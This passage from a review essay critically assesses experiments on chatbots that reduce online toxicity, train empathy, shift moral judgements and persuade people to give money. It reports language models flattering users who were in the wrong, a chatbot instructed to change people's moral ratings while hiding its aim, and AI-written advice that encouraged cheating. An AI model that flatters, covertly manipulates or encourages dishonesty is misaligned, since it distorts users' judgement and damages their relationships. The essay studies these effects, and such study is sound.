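*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested private conversations, which give people more time than a public reply and no audience to perform for. Working with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities, the researchers invited people whose toxic comments had just been removed to talk with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT models. About 12% agreed, without payment, for a total of 893 participants. The researchers randomly assigned these volunteers either to talk with the chatbot or to a control group that never heard from it.

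In the first wave, the chatbot asked people why they had written the comment, and some versions told stories to encourage them to see another person's side or cited the community's rules. Many participants found this condescending. In the second wave, the chatbot began with a broader question, such as what makes an online conversation productive. Signs of self-reflection rose from 12% of conversations to 34%, and hostility fell from 29% to 11%. But the invitation had also changed, and only 9% of people accepted it, down from 20%, so the second wave may have attracted more cooperative people.

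One participant described being lonely and answering rejection with pent-up anger, and others promised to spread less toxicity. But over the next four weeks, the people who had talked to a chatbot did not differ significantly from the control group on any measure, including how toxic their comments were and how often moderators removed them. People who had reflected on their behaviour changed no more than those who hadn't.

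Chatbots have changed people's stated opinions in other experiments, and this result helps show whether such changes carry over to behaviour. But the typical conversation had only three messages from each side, and some participants used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. People who were more toxic beforehand were also more likely to have hostile conversations, so the friendlier conversations tended to be with people who rarely wrote toxic comments and had little room to improve.

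*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (Lee, 2024), a University of Southern California news article, reports that in a study of Reddit communities devoted to hate, counterspeech changed users' behaviour only when it was hostile.

### Less hate or less posting

The best evidence that messages can change online conduct for months comes from an advertising campaign that used neither AI nor personal replies. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 73,136 Nigerian users of X who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate. For 20 weeks, the researchers targeted half of them with paid advertisements showing a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities encouraged better behaviour. Hateful posts fell by 2.5% compared with the control group. Fewer than half of those targeted received the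 video, and the estimated reduction among those who did was 5.5%. About three quarters of the effect remained over the four months after the campaign.

This preregistered trial had more than 25 times as many people as any of the reply experiments, so it could detect an effect they would have missed. It also repeated its message for months, while the reply experiments sent theirs once. But the celebrities' audience posted 4.6% less overall, and that decline lasted too. Hateful posts did not fall faster than other posts, so the campaign may have made people post less in general rather than made them kinder.

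The 2021 experiment has the same problem. People who received the empathy message sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets, but also about 92 fewer tweets in total. Minority users benefit from seeing less abuse whether people become less hostile or only post less. The distinction matters for judging whether empathy improves how someone treats others, because a person who stops posting after a rebuke may feel the same contempt as before. Gennaro and colleagues looked for this silencing effect in their larger experiment and found little evidence of it.

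### What an automatic count can and can't record

Thousands of people write too many posts for researchers to read, so studies rely mostly on software to count the hateful ones. Gennaro and colleagues counted a later tweet as xenophobic if it contained a word from their list and if Perspective, a Google tool that scores text, gave it at least a 50% probability of being severely toxic. Jahani and colleagues used a language model trained on Nigerian posts. The software applies the same rule to every group and has no data on who received a message, which removes one source of bias.

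It still makes mistakes, and they matter more when hate is rare. Suppose someone sends 1,000 tweets, six of them hateful, and the software catches 80% of hateful tweets but wrongly flags 0.5% of the others:

- Hateful tweets caught: 6 × 0.8 = 4.8
- Harmless tweets flagged: 994 × 0.005 ≈ 5.0
- Total recorded: about 9.8

If the person then halves the number of hateful tweets to three, the total falls only to about 7.4, a reduction of 24% instead of 50%. Such errors hide real improvement. The count can also exaggerate improvement, because someone who replaces a slur with a coded insult may disappear from it while being just as hateful.

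Bär and colleagues collected posts for the two weeks after the reply, but at most 100 per person. For very active users, 100 posts could cover only a few days, and the limit would hide a fall in their total number of posts.

Researchers also lose track of some of the people they most want to follow. In the 2021 experiment, about 15% of accounts (230) went private or were suspended by Twitter before the end. Gennaro and colleagues lost 14%, mostly to suspensions. Losses were generally similar across the groups, so they probably don't explain the effects on deletion. But the experiments provide little evidence about people whose posts were bad enough to get them banned.

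Researchers who count posts on one platform also can't tell where people went. Someone who posts 92 fewer tweets may be spending the time with family, or writing the same things in a private group or on a site with fewer rules. Foote and colleagues counted comments across all of Reddit, so they could detect a move to another community there but not to another site. Researchers could ask participants to share all their accounts, but then they would be studying volunteers who know that someone is watching. None of these experiments recorded how people who posted hate speech treated members of the minority they had targeted when they met them at work or in the street.

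## Practising empathy with a language model

Unlike the people who posted hate speech, who had not asked for help to change, some people already want to comfort someone but don't know what to say. Researchers have also tried language models with this group, using two designs. In one, the model suggests better wording while a person writes to someone in distress. In the other, the model plays the distressed person, and the user then gets feedback on the conversation.

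Writing help from a language model can improve a reply even if the writer learns nothing, while practice with one should teach a skill that people keep after they close the program. Both approaches have made people's messages more empathetic by the researchers' measures, but none of the trials tested how participants then treated a real person in need.

### Suggestions while writing

*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of AI writing help run in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers recruited 300 users of TalkLife, a platform where people support one another through mental health problems. All of them took a short lesson on empathy, then replied to ten old TalkLife posts. The researchers randomly assigned 139 people to write with HAILEY, a program that offered sentences to insert or substitute. It might suggest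 changing "Don't worry!" to "It must be a real struggle!" The other 161 wrote without help.

Software that rates empathy in text gave the assisted replies an average of 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the unassisted replies 1.48. The paper reports this as a 20% increase, but the difference is only 0.29 points, and both averages are in the bottom third of the scale. Other TalkLife users compared the replies and found the assisted one more empathetic 47% of the time and the unassisted one 37%. The gap in the software's ratings was larger among people who said afterwards that they had found the writing hard (1.74 against 1.25), but using HAILEY may have affected whether people said this.

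The original TalkLife replies to these posts averaged 1.11. Participants without HAILEY scored 0.37 points higher, which is more than HAILEY added. The short lesson may have helped, or the study may have attracted unusually caring volunteers.

Sharma and colleagues did not ask HAILEY's users to write more replies without it, so the trial can't show whether they had learned anything. About 70% of participants said they felt more confident giving support. The people who wrote the original posts did not rate the replies.

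The evidence is mixed on what happens when the help stops. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which live suggestions distracted learners, made them too reliant on the software and sometimes left them worse off without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* (da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) describes a more encouraging experiment by Tanana and colleagues, in which 151 people who were not therapists talked to a simulated client. Those who received feedback used 91% more "reflections" (saying back to clients what they have expressed) than the comparison group, and still used 76% more after the feedback stopped. This gain was in a single counselling habit, counted by software.

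Studies of newer writing tools have not settled the question. Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *PeerPen*, interviewed 15 people who had used a tool that drafts or revises replies to posts about mental health. The participants found writing easier and felt more confident, but wanted the replies to remain their own. Some worried that if such tools became common, readers would start to doubt replies that people had written without help. *CAIA in Practice* (2026) tested AI assistance with 34 professional counsellors in Germany, but trained students played the clients.

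### A simulated person in trouble

The largest trial of practising empathy with a language model comes from Matthew Groh's group at Northwestern University. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 American adults hold three four-minute text conversations with GPT-4o, which played someone with a believable problem, such as a lost job or a parent's death.

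The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. After each of the first two conversations, one group got written feedback from an AI coach, another got video instruction from a human expert, a third got both, and the control group went straight to the next conversation. The coach encouraged people to ask about the other person's feelings, acknowledge them and show that they had understood. It discouraged unrequested advice, dismissive remarks and talking about oneself. GPT-4o then scored all the conversations on these six behaviours.

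| Group | Average gain over the control group (standard deviations) | People who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | – | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

Improving "reliably" means improving by more than measurement error would explain. The coach produced a large average gain, but almost four in five of the people it coached did not improve reliably. The videos lasted only 92 seconds in total but had more than half the coach's effect.

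The same model did the coaching and the scoring, using the same list of good and bad behaviours for both, so coached participants were in effect learning the criteria they would be scored on. The scores do reflect something that people value, however. To check them, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 people to choose the more empathetic of two conversations. People chose the higher-scoring conversation 73% of the time when the scores differed by five points, and 93% of the time when they differed by ten.

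But the coach raised scores by only about 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues say that about two thirds of the time, an observer would prefer the conversation after coaching. Their own statistical model implies about 58% for a gap of that size, where 50% would mean no preference. The experiment took about 20 minutes, so the test came minutes after the feedback. GPT-4o again played the person in need of comfort.

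Practice without feedback may reduce empathy. In the trial by Louie, Shah and colleagues, 94 novice counsellors spent 20 minutes with a simulated patient, and a randomly chosen group could read AI feedback on their replies. All of them then talked to another simulated patient within the same 75-minute session, and software scored their skills. Empathy fell among those who had practised without feedback (d = −0.52) and rose slightly, but not significantly, among those who had feedback (d = 0.23). The difference between the groups was large (d = 0.72), mostly because of the decline in the group without feedback.

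The researchers have a convincing explanation. Their simulated patients resisted advice, so participants learned to give less of it. But the patients reacted much the same way to warm and cold replies, so participants had no reason to stay warm. A companion app that stays pleasant however its user behaves could have the same flaw.

A classroom trial by Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, measured skills after a longer gap. It followed 25 psychotherapy students for five weeks. After each practice session, the software randomly chose one of four ways to review it. Students gave the highest ratings to a version in which they compared their own words with the AI's alternatives line by line. They rated its usefulness 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for general questions without AI feedback. But students who had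 used this version asked fewer good questions in their next session, which they started whenever they liked. The researchers tested four skills, so a drop in one could be due to chance, but it is still a reason not to treat high ratings as evidence of learning.

### From simulated patients to human actors

A person who has learned to comfort a chatbot may not do as well with a human, whose face and voice react. Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, tested this with 51 clinicians and trainees. Each spoke by video to an actor playing a patient with advanced cancer. Then 26 spent 30 minutes with SOPHIE, an animated patient that also gives feedback, while the other 25 read about the same skills for the same time. Everyone then talked to an actor again. The actors and four other people who watched the recordings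 rated the conversations without knowing who had trained with SOPHIE.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the SOPHIE group's overall score improved by 0.09 more than the reading group's (95% interval 0.04 to 0.14). Reading was a good active control, and human judges did the scoring, which is more convincing than having a language model score the people it trained. This is the strongest recent result on whether a skill practised with software carries over to people.

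The starting scores weaken the evidence for SOPHIE, however. Both groups finished at 0.65 for empathy, the SOPHIE group up from 0.51 and the readers from 0.58. The SOPHIE group happened to start lower, and people who score unusually low once tend to score closer to the average next time, whatever they do in between, which may explain some of SOPHIE's apparent advantage. All the measurements also took place in one session.

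Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer trial at a British medical school, reported in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*. For three months, 22 students could practise with an AI-simulated patient alongside their usual course, while 28 took only the usual course. Examiners scored everyone in a practical exam at the end of the academic year. The AI group improved somewhat more, but the difference was not significant. A trial this small can reliably detect only a large effect (a d of about 0.8), so practice may still have helped.

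Earlier results were mixed too. Wang and colleagues describe a trial of 56 students in which those who practised with GPT patients scored 87 in a structured exam and those who did ordinary role play scored 74. In a larger trial by Tyrrell and colleagues, 378 students trained with either an AI or human actors, and those who trained with the AI reported slightly less skill afterwards. There was also evidence of carry-over before language models. *A scoping review on the use of virtual patients for enhancing empathy* includes a 2019 study in which medical students who used MPathic-VR, a simulation with virtual humans, communicated more empathetically in a practical exam than a control group.

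### Three flatmates in a headset

*CoEmpaTeam* (Kong, Feick and colleagues, 2026) puts language models inside virtual reality. The user and two talking avatars play flatmates who must renegotiate the house rules. One character is orderly, one is easygoing and one wants everybody to get along. The user plays each character in turn over three 20-minute sessions in two weeks, and so argues against positions they held a few days earlier.

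The researchers recruited 32 people and analysed the 22 who finished and met the screening criteria. Their average rating of how readily they take other people's perspectives rose from 3.36 to 3.70 on a five-point scale. The study had no control group, and participants could easily guess what the questionnaire was for. The timing is also suspicious because the rise appeared straight after the first session, yet the questionnaire asks about everyday habits, which participants could not have changed while still in the laboratory.

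In the following week, 16 people wrote three diary entries each. One described talking through an argument with a girlfriend about their schedules, and attributed greater patience to the sessions. The paper treats such accounts as evidence that the training carried over to daily life. They do concern real relationships, which the other trials did not examine, but the girlfriend was not asked for her account. Participants were also asked to describe how they had taken someone's perspective and whether the VR training had played a part, so the diaries were likely to contain such stories whether or not anything had changed.

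Kong and colleagues also call cognitive empathy a transferable skill, but the Stanford "Steve" and "James" experiment they cite found no detectable carry-over from one student to the other.

### Finding the words and being willing to help

A person can be willing to help without being very good at expressing empathy. Suppose a colleague's father dies. Someone who expresses empathy well will ask how she is coping, let her talk and not tell her that time heals. Someone who is willing to help will cover her shifts, or ring her again months later when everyone else has stopped. An uncle who tells her that at least her father had a long life, then drives four hours to help clear the house, is willing to help but not very good at expressing empathy.

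The trials show that participants wrote or said better things when comforting someone, which is a useful behavioural outcome because clumsy comfort can hurt. But the researchers had given them someone to comfort and often paid them for their time, and in Kumar and colleagues' experiment a timer fixed the length of each conversation. Participants had no opportunity to walk away from a person in need or give up anything to help one, so the trials could not have detected a change in willingness to help.

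One also cannot infer willingness from better wording. Kumar and colleagues found almost no relationship between how empathetic people said they were and how empathetic their messages were. After their conversations, 87% thought they had clearly shown understanding, but GPT-4o rated only 9% as having done so. The researchers call this "silent empathy", meaning that people feel for others but fail to express it. They say their coaching teaches expression and does not try to change what people feel. The gap may be smaller with a friend, because few people feel much for a chatbot that describes an invented bereavement.

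Better empathy skills could still plausibly lead people to help more. Kim and colleagues point out that many members of online support communities want to reply to someone in distress but don't, partly because they can't find the right words. Coaching could make them more likely to try. A support platform could test this by offering coaching to a random half of its volunteers, then counting how many posts each volunteer answers over the next few months and asking the recipients whether the replies helped.

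### How far the skill travels

| Trial | Compared with | Who judged | When | Who needed comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Writing without help | Software and TalkLife users | While the help was on | Authors of old posts |
| Kumar and colleagues | No feedback, or videos | GPT-4o, checked against human choices | Minutes later | GPT-4o |
| Louie and colleagues, 2025 | Practice without feedback | Software | Same session | A simulated patient |
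| Louie and colleagues, 2026 | Other ways of reviewing practice | Software | Next practice session | A simulated patient |
| Haut and colleagues | Reading | Human actors | Same session | An actor |
| Wang and colleagues | The usual course | Examiners | After three months of practice | An exam exercise |
| Kong and colleagues | No control group | The participants | After each session, then a week of diaries | Nobody in particular |

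The models in these trials were much less capable than current ones. Newer models would probably make more realistic patients and better coaches, so the gains could be larger today. But there would still be no evidence about how people behave a month later or with someone they know.

Close relationships may be the hardest case. Kumar and colleagues limited their trial to the kinds of conversation that strangers, acquaintances or colleagues have. They argue that the underlying skill is the same with a spouse or an old friend, but they did not test this. A spouse knows how the other person usually talks, and may find a textbook phrase such as "it sounds like you're feeling overwhelmed" more irritating than a short but sincere reply.

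There is even less evidence about real clients. Da Silva and colleagues found 73 sources on AI in the training and supervision of therapists. One described a university clinic that used AI-supported supervision, where clients' depression and anxiety declined. But the clients were also receiving therapy, and their therapists had human supervisors too, so it is unclear how much the AI contributed. Human supervision has not been clearly shown to help clients either. A recent meta-analysis that da Silva and colleagues cite found that it had only a small, non-significant effect on patients' symptoms.

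## Chatbot conversations that shift moral judgement

Practising with a language model can improve what people say to someone in distress, but the trials that showed this did not try to change people's views about right and wrong. Other researchers have used chatbots to try to change those views. In a small experiment in Hong Kong, five-minute conversations changed young adults' views of how immoral it is to do things such as favour a relative at work, and the researchers report that the change lasted two weeks. Larger experiments have tested whether a flattering chatbot makes people less willing to apologise, whether AI advice encourages cheating, and whether a chatbot can persuade people to give money away. AI influenced people in most of these experiments, but in whichever direction the researchers chose, and the effect on giving was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

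In the best-known precedent, which concerned facts rather than morals, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that argued against it (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports that belief fell by about 20% among 2,190 believers and that the effect lasted two months. A follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), examined why such conversations work. The effect remained when the researchers disclosed that the AI meant to persuade, halved the length of its replies or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts and arguments. Larger changes in belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. The method may therefore suit moral questions less well, since people can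 agree on all the facts about a manager who promotes a relative and still disagree about how wrong the promotion is.

### Eight conversations in Hong Kong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested moral judgement with 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each went through eight rounds, which ran as follows:

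1. The participant read a one-sentence scenario, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participant rated how immoral it was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment the person deserved.
2. The participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies.
3. The participant rated the same scenario again.

In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one or the other at random if it was exactly 5. In the other four rounds, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

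The researchers instructed the chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach" and never to reveal which way it was trying to shift a participant's judgement. It asked about the wrongdoer's motives and the pressure he was under if the aim was to make someone more lenient, and about irreversible harm if the aim was to make them stricter. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

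| What the chatbot did | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatted about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages come from the 26 people who experienced persuasion in both directions and completed the follow-up. Among all 47, the shift towards leniency was slightly larger, from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81. Both shifts were significant at both dates.

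According to the paper's summary, the effects also grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings moved only a little further between the second and third ratings, and that change was far from statistically significant. Cohen's d for the shift towards strictness, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about 0.95 at both dates.

Punishment ratings followed the chatbot's position less closely. Immediately after the conversations, they had moved slightly in its direction overall (p = 0.026), but this effect had gone by the follow-up two weeks later (p = 0.624). When the chatbot had argued for strictness, however, participants recommended significantly more punishment at the follow-up, though not immediately after the conversations. Teng and colleagues point out that they had instructed the chatbot to change ratings of immorality, not of punishment.

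They also conclude that participants did not notice the persuasion, because participants found the persuading chatbot and the neutral one equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still like it as much as a neutral one.

### How ratings drift without persuasion

The results are hard to interpret because the chatbot was set to push high ratings down and low ratings up, and ratings tend to move that way on their own. An unusually high or low score often partly reflects mood or luck, which will probably be different next time. This effect, called regression to the mean, may also explain some of SOPHIE's apparent advantage.

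Suppose a student has no firm opinion of a teacher who hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. On different days she would rate it 4, 5 or 6, each equally often, and nothing a chatbot says affects her:

- If she first says 6, the chatbot argues for leniency. Her next rating averages 5, so the chatbot seems to have lowered it by a point.
- If she first says 4, the chatbot argues for strictness. Her next rating again averages 5, so the chatbot seems to have raised it by a point.
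- If the chatbot talks about cats, her 6s still fall and her 4s still rise, but averaged together they stay at 5.

A chatbot with no effect would therefore appear to persuade people in both directions while the control ratings stayed flat, which is the pattern in the Hong Kong table. The paper's overall "persuasion index" has the same weakness, because it counts every move in the chatbot's direction as a success, while rises and falls in the control rounds cancel out.

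Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, showed that this statistical effect can look like social influence. They had 13 students rate the attractiveness of 280 faces. A computer then generated a "group rating" for each face, usually higher or lower than the student's own, but never displayed it. Half an hour later, the students rated the faces again. A standard analysis found that their ratings had moved towards the undisplayed group ratings (p < 0.001). The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar first ratings.

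In *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015) added a control group to the same kind of experiment. They found that only part of the shift was a statistical distortion caused by regression toward the mean, and that part was real social influence.

A rough calculation suggests how much regression could matter in Hong Kong. The expected second rating is the overall average plus the correlation between the two ratings times the first rating's distance from that average. Teng and colleagues do not report how closely ratings two weeks apart correlate. If the correlation were 0.75 and the overall average 5.4, as in the control rounds, the ratings would change as follows without any persuasion:

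- Scenarios that started high: 5.4 + 0.75 × (7.49 − 5.4) ≈ 6.97
- Scenarios that started low: 5.4 + 0.75 × (3.19 − 5.4) ≈ 3.74

The first figure equals the rating that participants gave two weeks after the chatbot argued for leniency. The second accounts for over a third of the rise after the chatbot argued for strictness. If the correlation were higher, regression would account for less of both changes. The shift towards strictness is therefore more convincing, though it is based on only 26 people.

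### The check in the supplement

Teng and colleagues tested for regression to the mean by dividing the control scenarios into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Straight after the conversations, ratings had changed for the scenarios the chatbot argued about, but not for control scenarios that started on the same side of the scale. The difference was barely significant for leniency (p = 0.045) and clearer for strictness (p = 0.008). This is good evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect. Five minutes is also too short for much regression, because people remember the number they have just given.

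The check on the two-week result is much weaker, because it compares only the second rating with the third. Over those two weeks, ratings of control scenarios that had started high fell significantly (p = 0.005), while ratings of those for which the chatbot had argued for leniency barely changed. The gap between the two sets must therefore have narrowed, although the researchers take the steady ratings as proof that persuasion lasted. The supplement includes no test of whether a gap remained at two weeks. For scenarios that started low, the control ratings also rose, though not significantly.

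Even the immediate effect may not be due to the chatbot's arguments. Participants spent five minutes thinking about four of the scenarios and five minutes talking about something else after the other four. Perhaps anyone who considers a case for that long finds reasons to moderate an extreme opinion. A better experiment would have the chatbot discuss every scenario and argue in a randomly assigned direction, sometimes for strictness with people who were already strict. Regression and reflection would then affect both groups equally, so any difference between the groups would come from the persuasion.

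Even if such an experiment confirmed the result, it would still concern ratings of other people's behaviour, which count as attitudes on the ladder of outcomes. Someone who comes to see favouritism as more immoral may still help a cousin get a job. It is also unclear whether harsher or more lenient judgements would be an improvement, and the chatbot would argue for either just as readily. The scenarios included a father who requires his son to become an airline pilot and a drunk woman who kisses several strangers on a bus. A person who judges the woman more harshly has not obviously become kinder.

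### A chatbot that takes the user's side

A persuading chatbot needs instructions, but many ordinary chatbots influence moral judgement without any, by telling users that they were right. Researchers call the tendency to agree with or flatter the user sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They gave the models 11,587 requests and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

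| Requests | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by the models |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | 48% "more" |
| Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | – | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that AI models endorsed users 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to be the average of three gaps in percentage points, since a percentage increase can't be calculated from a human rate of zero. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of users who asked for general advice.

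The Decoder reproduces one of the Reddit cases, in which someone hung rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had not provided bins.

The human rate in the table is zero by design, because the researchers chose posts whose writers Reddit's readers had condemned. A second group of people would have sided with some of those writers. Cheng and colleagues report that their conclusion holds when they use online workers' judgements instead, but the choice of comparison remains disputed. Simanaitis Says (2026), a personal blog, quotes an exchange in *Science* in which a critic, Meng, argued that people are also likely to flatter. Cheng and colleagues replied that any single human baseline is imperfect,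 because users treat one chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. Someone who has quarrelled with a sister is more likely to consult a loyal friend than a panel of strangers.

### Less willing to apologise

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments to test how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers instructed the chatbot either to side with the participant about as often as commercial models do or not to side with them.

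| Experiment | People | Belief in being right (1 to 7) | Willingness to repair the relationship (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | 2.04 higher | 1.45 lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 801 | 1.53 higher | 1.03 lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 1.04 higher | 0.49 lower |

In the live conversations, which are the closest to ordinary use, willingness to repair the relationship was about 10% lower with the flattering AI than with the critical one (95% interval for the difference 0.22 to 0.75 points). A warm tone made no difference to these two outcomes, and neither did whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written the reply, although they trusted the supposed human more.

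Participants reported only their intention to repair the conflict. They rated how likely they were to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they did. The closest thing to a behavioural outcome was an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those with the critical AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the flattering one. However, writing an apology for a researcher is much easier than giving one to the person involved.

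The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may explain the result. A chatbot that discusses only the user's feelings and reasons keeps the user's attention there, whereas the empathy exercises in schools and probation offices were meant to direct it towards someone else.

### Flattery against criticism or neutrality

All three experiments compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, so they can't show which of the two changed people's minds. Perspective-taking studies had the same problem when they used instructions to stay objective as the comparison. The flattering chatbot may have made people more stubborn, or it may have had no effect while the critical chatbot made people more willing to apologise. The second possibility would be encouraging, because it would mean that an AI can persuade people to make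 peace.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people that compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, which presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. After a single conversation about a conflict, users of the flattering AI neither blamed the other person more nor took that person's perspective less than users of the neutral AI.

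The two results are compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues measured blame and perspective-taking in this experiment, and a person can stop wanting to apologise without thinking any worse of the other side. Cheng and colleagues also say that they left out a neutral chatbot because participants often read neutral replies as quiet approval. If participants in the later experiment did the same, both groups felt supported and would probably differ little. An experiment comparing flattering, neutral and critical chatbots with no chatbot would show people's initial judgements and which kind of reply changes them.

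Users have little reason to look for the critical version. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering AI more and said they were more likely to return to it with similar questions (13% higher in two of the experiments), though this is again an intention. Many described the AI as objective, fair or honest when it had only repeated their own view. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one valued its objectivity.

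Companies that train models on users' ratings, or that want users to come back, therefore have an incentive to keep some flattery. That incentive has not changed, although the percentages in the 2026 *Science* paper may not describe current chatbots because newer models have come out since.

### Advice for people who can cheat

Participants in the sycophancy experiments gave up nothing by saying they would apologise, but in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) money was at stake. The 1,817 online participants each rolled a die in private and reported the result. Each point reported was worth 50 pence, so a six was worth £3, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of the participants. Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but honest reports from a large group average 3.5, so the amount by which a group's average exceeds 3.5 measures how much the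 group cheated.

Before reporting, most participants read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. People had written some of the advice, and GPT-J, an early language model, had generated the rest after training on theirs. These are the results for participants who did not know which source their advice came from:

| Advice | Average report | Reported a six |
|---|---|---|
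| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Honest, from AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Dishonest, from AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |

Without advice, people reported 0.48 more than the average expected from honest reporting. Dishonest AI advice more than doubled this excess, to 1.09, while honest advice made no detectable difference. Dishonest advice still inflated reports when participants knew an AI had written it, with an average report of 4.61.

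The evidence that honest advice failed is weaker than the evidence that dishonest advice worked. The 95% interval for honest AI advice runs from 0.28 points below the group without advice to 0.31 above it. That group cheated by only 0.48 points on average, so honest advice could have prevented more than half of the cheating without the experiment detecting it. The average across all four groups that read honest advice, including those who knew its source, was about 3.97, which also shows no sign of such a benefit.

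Dishonest advice also gave people an excuse to take money they wanted, whereas honest advice repeated a rule that everyone knew, and following it meant giving up money. People who read dishonest advice and knew its source rated cheating as more justifiable than readers of honest advice did (41 against 28 on a scale of 100). An AI companion that encouraged its user to be fair would often face the same difficulty as the honest advice, because fairness tends to matter most when it means giving something up.

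GPT-J is far weaker than current models, and each participant read one passage and could not discuss it. A modern chatbot that responded to people's excuses might be better at promoting honesty, and presumably dishonesty too.

### Talking people into giving

Newer experiments have tested conversations with much stronger models, and some have recorded acts that benefit other people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which models talked to people for about seven minutes about a real petition. The causes included nuclear disarmament, child poverty and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to visit a separate website and enter their name and email address.

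In the first experiment, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition than people who had talked to an AI about something neutral, and they gave the organisation behind it about 8 pence more from a bonus. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely to sign. These effects are as large as the difference between the headset and the printed story in the Stanford homelessness research, and they come from far larger samples.

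The experiments also tested whether changing people's opinions is a good way to change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, then eight persuasion strategies. In both comparisons, a version's effect on opinions correlated only weakly with its effect on signing (r = 0.05 and r = 0.18), though with so few versions, the data can't rule out a moderate relationship. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their opinion of the petition. It was the worst of the eight for getting them to sign it, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

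A likely reason is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. The letter-writing exercise about refugees seemed to work in a similar way. A chatbot can therefore increase good deeds without improving anyone's values, and it can also change moral ratings without affecting conduct.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, including a trial with Save the Children. The team recruited 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Participants had a text conversation with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, with an AI about a neutral topic. They did not know whether they were talking to a person. The main outcome was how much of a £1 bonus they then gave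 away.

| Conversation with | People | Extra donation, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3 pence (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0) |
| A professional canvasser | 1,019 | 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6) |

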